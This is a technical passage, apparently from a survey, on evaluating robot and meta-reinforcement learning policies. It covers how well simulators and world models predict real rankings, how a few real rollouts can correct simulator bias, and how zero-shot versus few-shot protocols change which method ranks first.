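Simulators differ widely in how closely their ranking of policies matches the ranking from real rollouts. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 real rollouts of five policies. Their average rank correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. One simulator matched the real order exactly when the wording of instructions changed but had a correlation of zero when lighting and image quality changed. Training the policies briefly in the best simulator before testing raised its average to 0.88. That training would have to exclude the test contexts for the simulated score to be zero-shot.

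Learned world models can replace a hand-built simulator by predicting what the robot's cameras would record. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real results across eight policies, using 100 hours of computation on a single graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its model received each policy's sequence of actions as input. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model can evaluate an attempt than that it can replace one.

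High correlations can be misleading when the policies differ widely, because almost any simulator can separate a good policy from a very poor one. In their tests of AnyRank, Badithela and colleagues used another world model to predict the results of RoboArena policies. For six policies with real scores between 0.35 and 0.46, the correlation was only 0.05. A world model tuned to a single towel-folding task reached a correlation of 0.89, but using its predictions to plan the real trials reduced their number only from 204 to 195.

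The direction of the error also varies, so an evaluator can't correct it by subtracting a standard amount. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated scores were slightly too high for four types of policy.

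For unseen dynamics, the main concern is whether a stand-in remains accurate after conditions change. The DeepMind system predicted fairly well how much new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects would hurt a policy's performance, with a correlation of 0.86, but none of its tests deliberately varied friction or motor strength. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy's actual success collapse, but a world model still predicted high success. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model's video showed a clean lift. The paper attributes this error to the model having seen mostly successful attempts in training.

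There is less evidence for walking robots. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes evaluation frameworks as more limited for locomotion than for manipulation. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) compares simulated and real rankings of humanoid walking policies, with and without disturbances, but the policies came from only two training seeds. Singh's audit used no real robot, but it gives a reason not to judge a stand-in by its short-term predictions. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the learned simulator. All 18 predicted both one and eight steps ahead better than the original, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Testing each simulator with a policy already known to walk was a better guide, though the evidence for this comes only from a secondary test.

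A few real episodes can correct a simulator's bias. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues run some test conditions both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. Their estimate is

average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired runs

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs have an 80% success rate, and 60 paired runs have a success rate of 79% in simulation and 60% on the robot. Subtracting the 19-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 61%. This correction reduces the number of real trials needed only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. If the simulated and real results vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. In tests with a robot arm, the method saved over 25% of real trials when the paired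 results had a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59, and none at about −0.05.

The conditions run both in simulation and in reality must be a random sample of those in the test. Pairs with light loads on dry floors can't correct the simulator's error for a 15 kg load on an oily floor, so evaluators still have to run real episodes under the unusual dynamics. Simulation is more useful for choosing which policies and contexts to test in those episodes.

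### A reporting template

Besides the protocol itself, a report should include:

- The average return or success rate for each episode index, with the number of contexts, episodes per context and training runs.
- An interval for each average, based on whole contexts and training runs.
- Results for the worst contexts.
- The number and severity of failures during practice.
- What the evaluator cleared or froze between runs, and the result of the repeated-seed check.
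- Real and simulated results in separate columns.

When each context has only one episode, a context may look worse than the others by chance. If 200 contexts were equally hard and σ_w were 50, the lowest return would still be about 137 points below the average. The evaluator can choose groups of contexts in advance, such as all loads above 10 kg, and report their averages. The evaluator can also run new episodes in the contexts that looked worst and report only the new results.

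The table shows invented results for one trained walking policy in 60 contexts, with one three-episode lifetime in each. Success means finishing without a fall.

| Episode | Success | 95% interval | Success with loads above 10 kg | Falls | Falls that needed repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first attempt) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 47–71% | 6 of 20 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 (after one episode) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 63–84% | 11 of 20 | 15 | 1 |
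| 3 (after two episodes) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 74–92% | 15 of 20 | 9 | 0 |

With heavy loads, the first-episode success rate is only 30%, which the average doesn't show. The overlap between the intervals for the first two episodes doesn't show that one practice episode was useless, because both rows come from the same 60 lifetimes. To test the gain, the evaluator should compare the number of lifetimes with a success in the first episode but not the second to the number with a success in the second but not the first.

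## How the protocol changes which method ranks first

Results reported by episode can show one policy leading in the first episode and another in the third. Several studies have scored the same methods under more than one protocol, so their results can be used to check how often the ranking changes and whether the changes are larger than the noise.

### Six methods with and without practice

Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, compared six methods for offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on recordings from many tasks and must then act in a new one. All six estimate the new task with a context encoder and differ mainly in how they train that encoder. They trained each method with six random seeds on 20 tasks, then tested it on ten new tasks from the same range.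 In the zero-shot test, the agent starts with an empty estimate and updates it at every step. The few-shot test allows the agent three trajectories in the test environment.

One of the nine environments is a simulated two-legged walker that must move as fast as possible over floors with different friction. The table gives each method's rank and its average return with a 95% interval.

| Method | Few-shot, in range | Zero-shot, in range | Zero-shot, out of range |
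|---|---|---|---|
| Nakhaei and colleagues' method | 563.6 ± 33.5 (1st) | 578.2 ± 13.6 (1st) | 474.1 ± 30.3 (4th) |
| UNICORN-SUP | 539.1 ± 13.7 (2nd) | 476.7 ± 32.4 (6th) | 435.2 ± 53.8 (6th) |
| FOCAL | 532.3 ± 46.7 (3rd) | 522.0 ± 32.8 (3rd) | 473.7 ± 36.5 (5th) |
| Multi-step version of UNICORN-SS | 526.1 ± 47.8 (4th) | 510.1 ± 81.6 (4th) | 475.6 ± 33.2 (2nd) |
| CSRO | 521.8 ± 34.4 (5th) | 503.7 ± 39.5 (5th) | 475.1 ± 22.5 (3rd) |
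| UNICORN-SS | 485.5 ± 57.8 (6th) | 522.1 ± 21.6 (2nd) | 484.6 ± 25.0 (1st) |

Within the training range, UNICORN-SUP ranks above UNICORN-SS when trial rollouts are allowed and below it when they aren't. The other four methods rank the same under both protocols.

The evidence for this swap is weak. UNICORN-SS beats FOCAL for second place in the zero-shot test by only 0.1 points, and its intervals overlap with UNICORN-SUP's under both protocols. UNICORN-SUP leads UNICORN-SS by 53.6 points with practice and trails it by 45.4 without, a swing of 99 points. If the four averages are independent, the swing is about 2.7 standard errors, and one that large would happen by chance in roughly one of every 160 comparisons. But six methods in nine environments give 135 comparisons, so one such swing wouldn't be surprising even if practice helped every method equally.

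Nakhaei and colleagues' own method has a better-supported lead, at least without practice. Its zero-shot interval lies above those of four of the other five methods, whereas its few-shot interval overlaps with all five. Within the training range, it came first in all nine environments under both protocols, but practice changed which method came second in five of them. The top method did change at more extreme friction, although the top five were then within 11 points of each other.

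Practice lowered the average score in 17 of the 54 combinations of method and environment. Most of these drops are small, but in an environment where a robot finger must spin an object at a hidden target speed, five of the six methods did worse with practice. UNICORN-SS fell from 671.9 zero-shot to 515.9 few-shot. For four of the five, the zero-shot and few-shot intervals don't overlap, so noise probably doesn't explain the drops.

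The cause may be how the agents combine evidence. The encoder averages over all the transitions it receives, and Nakhaei and colleagues point out that transitions in which the finger isn't touching the object contain little information about the task. Three extra trajectories could add many of these and dilute the useful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own method also averages its evidence and improved slightly with practice.

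The description of the few-shot protocol is also incomplete. Nakhaei and colleagues write that the agent has to infer the task from interaction during the test, which suggests that it collects the three trajectories itself. They don't state whether the score covers those trajectories or only a later episode. In lifetime notation, the test could have K = 3 and H = 4 or K = 2 and H = 3, which both give the agent unscored practice, or K = 0 and H = 3, which gives it none.

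### Practice matters more for hidden goals than for changed physics

Practice helped much more in some of Nakhaei and colleagues' nine environments than in others. In each of the two that changed only the physics (the walker's friction and a one-legged hopper's mass), the average few-shot score over the six methods was about 2% higher than the zero-shot score. When a four-legged robot had to walk in a hidden direction, practice raised the average by 19%.

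A likely reason is that running forward is right on every floor, so an agent can do it without any evidence about friction, whereas an agent with no evidence about the direction will probably set off the wrong way. Reversed motors should behave more like a hidden direction, so practice may change the ranking more in that case.

Single results are too noisy to show such differences reliably. In the hidden-direction task, practice raised the score of Nakhaei and colleagues' method by 107 points. But their paper gives two zero-shot averages for that method on that task in separate comparisons, 755.7 and 649.9, which differ by almost as much. The 19% figure is more convincing because all six methods improved.

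*Meta-DT* (2024) found the same pattern earlier, when it compared a method based on a transformer, a network that processes sequences, with four others. In the few-shot test, every method can use a fixed number of trajectories to identify the task. Each method has only the data its own policy collects while being scored in the zero-shot test.

When only the hopper's physics varied, all five methods kept the same order and lost between 1% and 4% without the extra trajectories. When the walker's physics varied, losses ranged from 2% to 11%. One baseline, Generalized DT, moved from 20 points behind CSRO to 7 points ahead, but the standard errors are between 12 and 25 points, so this is weak evidence of a real change in ranking.

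The results were very different for a robot that had to run either forward or backward without being told which. Without the extra trajectories, the four baselines lost between 64% and 77% of their return, whereas Meta-DT lost 11%. Meta-DT ranked first in both settings, but its few-shot lead was negligible (608 to 590), while its zero-shot return was two and a half times the best baseline's (542 to 212).

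The order of the four baselines also changed for the four-legged robot with a hidden direction. Prompt-DT ranked first with the extra trajectories (few-shot), at 287, and last without them (zero-shot), at 151. CSRO moved from third, at 252, to first, at 236, when the trajectories were removed. CSRO's zero-shot lead over Prompt-DT is well established, at nearly six times its standard error, but Prompt-DT's few-shot lead over CSRO is not, because it is smaller than its standard error.

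### Data that the agent did not collect

Prompt-DT normally takes demonstrations of the new task, so the zero-shot test removed an input it was trained to use. *Meta-DT* describes changing the baselines to run without such data. Their drops in performance may therefore reflect the mismatch between training and testing. A version of Prompt-DT trained to start without a demonstration might have had a smaller drop.

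Qian and colleagues ran two tests that differ in how the agent gets the data it uses to identify the task. In what they call the offline test, the agent receives recordings from the test task. In the online test, it acts at random at the start of the episode, estimates the task from those steps and then follows its policy. The return includes the random steps, so the online test has K = 0 and H = 1.

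The offline test gives methods more help than it may seem to. Qian and colleagues trained a separate agent from scratch on each of their 40 tasks, including the ten test tasks, and kept its data. The recordings therefore range from early exploration to skilled behaviour in the test environment itself. A robot facing an unfamiliar load would have no comparable data unless another robot had already learned to carry that load.

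The table gives average returns over three seeds for two tasks with hidden goals. In the first, a four-legged robot has to walk in an unknown direction. In the second, a point has to find a target and receives rewards only rarely.

| Method | Direction, recordings supplied | Direction, own data | Target, recordings supplied | Target, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues' method | 236 | 230 | 42 | 21 |
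| UNICORN | 210 | 140 | 40 | 6 |
| FOCAL | 194 | 115 | 28 | 5 |
| CORRO | 183 | 149 | 38 | 10 |
| CSRO | 141 | 109 | 13 | 4 |

On the second task, UNICORN earns almost as much as the winner with supplied recordings, but less than a third of the winner's return when the agents gather their own data. On the first task, the same change cuts UNICORN's return by a third and moves CORRO from fourth to second. CORRO's lead over UNICORN is only nine points, though, and both results vary by nearly 40.

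Such losses occur because an encoder can learn to recognise how the recorded agent behaved as well as how the environment responded. If the recorded robots in one task tended to turn left, the encoder may associate left turns with that task. An agent that moves differently during the test then produces misleading evidence about the task.

Qian and colleagues' method didn't rank first on every task. When a robot had to run at a hidden speed with frequent rewards, the method ranked second with supplied recordings. With data it collected itself, it fell behind CSRO, FOCAL and UNICORN, though by no more than four points. When the hopper's physics varied, scores changed little between supplied recordings and self-collected data. UNICORN scored 296 and 289, CSRO 236 and 242, FOCAL 253 and 245, and Qian and colleagues' method 276 and 279.

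Some research makes supplied data part of the problem definition. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a limited dataset from the test task before it acts there. This is reasonable if such data will be available when the agent is deployed. If not, the ranking may favour a method that will fail to identify the task by itself.

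Comparisons can also mix protocols. *Contextual Transformer for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports zero-shot results for its own method, while the competing methods receive data from the test task in advance. This disadvantages its own method, so its wins are, if anything, understated. Its one loss to FOCAL, the strongest competitor, on a walker with varied physical parameters, is harder to interpret. FOCAL might have won because it handles new physics better or because it had extra data.

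### Scores from one episode to the next

A curve of return by episode gives more detail than a pair of scores. In VariBAD's original 2020 tests on simulated walking and running robots, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL, which keeps one guess about the task for a whole episode, performed well only from the third. PEARL's zero-shot score accurately reflects a single attempt but gives little idea of how well it performs after two practice episodes.

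In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) retested VariBAD, PEARL and RL² alongside MAML and three transformer-based agents. They gave all the methods the same budget of training experience in each benchmark and the same test procedure. Their own agent, METTA, has one memory that updates at every step and resets at the start of each episode, and another that stores a short summary of each completed episode for use in later ones.

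When METTA had to run at a hidden target speed, its return was high in the first episode and stayed stable over later ones. Its score would then be similar with almost any K. In a maze with a reward only at a hidden goal, later episodes mattered more, and Najar and colleagues measured how much the agents explored over ten episodes:

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps before success or time limit |
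|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

An overlap of 1.00 means that TrMRL, a transformer-based agent, visited the same parts of the maze in each episode as in the one before. *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) describes TrMRL as estimating the task from only the five most recent transitions. This may explain the overlap, because after a few steps in a new episode the agent has no record of the previous one. Practice episodes don't help such an agent, however many the protocol allows.

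Shala and colleagues designed their agent, ECET, to use earlier episodes. One transformer summarises a sample of transitions from each episode, and a second combines the summaries. ECET still repeated most of its route in the maze. Najar and colleagues attribute this to ECET reading only a short stretch of each episode, which rarely contains useful evidence when rewards are so sparse. They ran the competing agents with the default settings from those agents' published code, and a longer stretch might have helped.

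Najar and colleagues also removed each of METTA's memories in turn. Without the step-by-step updates, the agent did much worse in the first episode of a task that involved pushing an object to a hidden goal. It improved over later episodes but was still behind after 25. A zero-shot test would detect the weakness in the first episode but not the later improvement.

Without the episode summaries, METTA succeeded on about 30% of attempts at unseen types of robot-arm task, compared with over 50% for the full agent. A zero-shot test can't show this benefit, because the agent has no summaries to read in its first episode. An evaluator who used only a zero-shot test could conclude that the summaries were useless and remove them.

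These tests vary target speeds, goal positions or the type of task, and none isolates a change in physics. They are therefore better evidence of how memory and protocol interact than of which agent would adapt best to a heavier load.

### Simple methods with the same information

A complicated method can also rank first because the simpler ones had less information. In *Meta-Q-Learning* (2020), Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues gave Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a summary of the agent's past trajectory as an extra input. They trained it to maximise average return across the training tasks, as domain randomization does, and it was competitive with the specialised meta-reinforcement learning methods of the time. Some of those methods' apparent advantage over ordinary policies may therefore have come from having the history as input.

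In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained one agent on many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then continued training it on each new task. On image-based benchmarks that included video games and simulated robot arms, this worked as well as or better than meta-reinforcement learning.

That finding depends on the protocol. With K = 0 and H = 1, fine-tuning can make little difference, and the agent is close to an ordinary policy trained on many tasks. With hundreds of practice episodes, a general method has time to catch up with one that learned to adapt quickly. Either fine-tuning or meta-reinforcement learning could therefore rank first in a fair test, depending on how much practice the test allows.

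A newer result suggests that the type of task also matters. Nakhaei and colleagues compared their method with DreamerV3, the general-purpose agent to which DALI adds a context encoder. They cleared DreamerV3's memory at the start of each test. DreamerV3's score was 96% of their method's when the hopper's mass varied and 90% when the walker's friction varied. When the four-legged robot had to find a hidden direction, DreamerV3 scored −3.6 and their method scored 649.9.

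Part of that failure may come from training on recordings. Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that DreamerV3 learned to exploit errors in its own world model, which it would normally correct by acting in the real environment. But the results on mass and friction are close enough that an evaluator who tests such changes should include a general-purpose agent with memory, since the difference may not justify a more complicated method.

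### Why the order changes

One cause is a difference between the lifetime an agent trained for and the one in the test. Suppose that exploring in the first episode lowers that episode's score by 60 points and raises every later episode's score by 10. Over a lifetime of five episodes, exploring loses 20 points overall, so an agent trained for that lifetime learns not to do it. Exploring would gain 180 points over 25 episodes, but the agent has already learned not to explore. Najar and colleagues trained METTA on lifetimes of five episodes for most of their benchmarks and tested it on 25. METTA may have performed below its potential in the later episodes, because its training did not reward exploration that needs more than five episodes to produce a net gain.

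The opposite mismatch can also occur, as with the agent that skids in a scored first episode because it trained with free practice. To compare methods fairly under one protocol, the evaluator should train each method for the test's K and H wherever the method allows it.

Averaging over episodes can hide a change in how methods rank. An average return of 81 over five episodes could come from an agent that earns 81 every time or from one that earns 40, 80, 95, 95 and 95. The first agent earns about twice as much in the first episode but clearly less by the third. Averaging over environments causes a similar problem. Four of Nakhaei and colleagues' nine environments vary only the goal and three vary both the goal and the robot's body, so an overall ranking would mainly reflect how well each method infers goals.

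Scoring agents by their best episode favours inconsistent ones. Suppose agent A averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and agent B averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten normally distributed returns is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so A's best episode will be around 78 and B's around 91, although A is better in a typical episode. Zhang and colleagues' use of this score could obscure the main advantage of their cautious driving agent, which is that its bad episodes are less bad.

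The rewards an agent sees during the test can also change how methods rank. Qian and colleagues removed the previous reward from their agent's input and tested it on three tasks with hidden goals. In the task of finding a rarely rewarded target, removing the reward made little difference when the agent was given recordings, but performance dropped substantially when it had to gather its own data. A ranking based on supplied recordings would therefore underestimate how much the agent relies on rewards.

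Nakhaei and colleagues trained a version of their encoder only to predict what happens next, without also teaching it to tell tasks apart. On a runner with varying body length and target speed, this version did about as well as the full one, scoring 941.5 against 944.8. With a hidden walking direction, which affects only the reward, it scored 487.5 against the full version's 863.1. An evaluator testing how a method handles new physics shouldn't reject it for failing a test of hidden goals, and should check that every method in the comparison receives the same signals.

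### Whether zero-shot scoring is neutral

Zero-shot scoring can seem neutral because every agent starts with no data from the test environment, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many practice episodes to allow or who collects the practice data. It also avoids the advantage that UNICORN got from supplied recordings and that Prompt-DT may have got from demonstrations.

But choosing K = 0 still favors some methods over others. A zero-shot test measures the full ability of a robust policy, but only the first-episode performance of an agent that learns across episodes. The results would leave out PEARL's improvement by the third episode, the benefit of METTA's episode summaries, and the later gains of the exploring agent in the earlier example.

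Zero-shot scoring is justified if the robot will have only one attempt, because later improvement is then worthless. This justification depends on the intended use, not on the protocol being neutral. The same reasoning supports K = 2 for a robot that will have two supervised practice runs before starting work.

Few-shot scoring favours agents that use practice well. If the report leaves out what happened during practice, the scoring also favours agents that take risks. If agents are given data instead of collecting their own, it favours methods that are good at using recorded data, whether or not they can explore. A fixed number of practice episodes can also lower the score of an agent that handles extra evidence badly, as in the finger-spinning task.

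The effect of the protocol depends on the test dynamics. In the three comparisons that varied a hopper's or a walker's physics, the protocol usually changed scores by a few percent, and the changes in order were within the noise. In such cases, a zero-shot ranking is probably a reasonable guide to the ranking after a little practice, at least for the kinds of agents those studies tested. It is much less reliable when the right action depends on something the agent can't guess, such as which way a motor turns.

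Before deciding, an evaluator can check this in simulation by running each method for three consecutive episodes in each of a few dozen contexts, keeping its memory across the three episodes, and plotting the average return for each episode. The comparison should include at least one agent trained for three-episode lifetimes, because agents trained only for a single episode may never explore enough to improve. If the curves cross by more than their uncertainty, a zero-shot score alone will give the wrong ranking for a robot that is allowed to practise.
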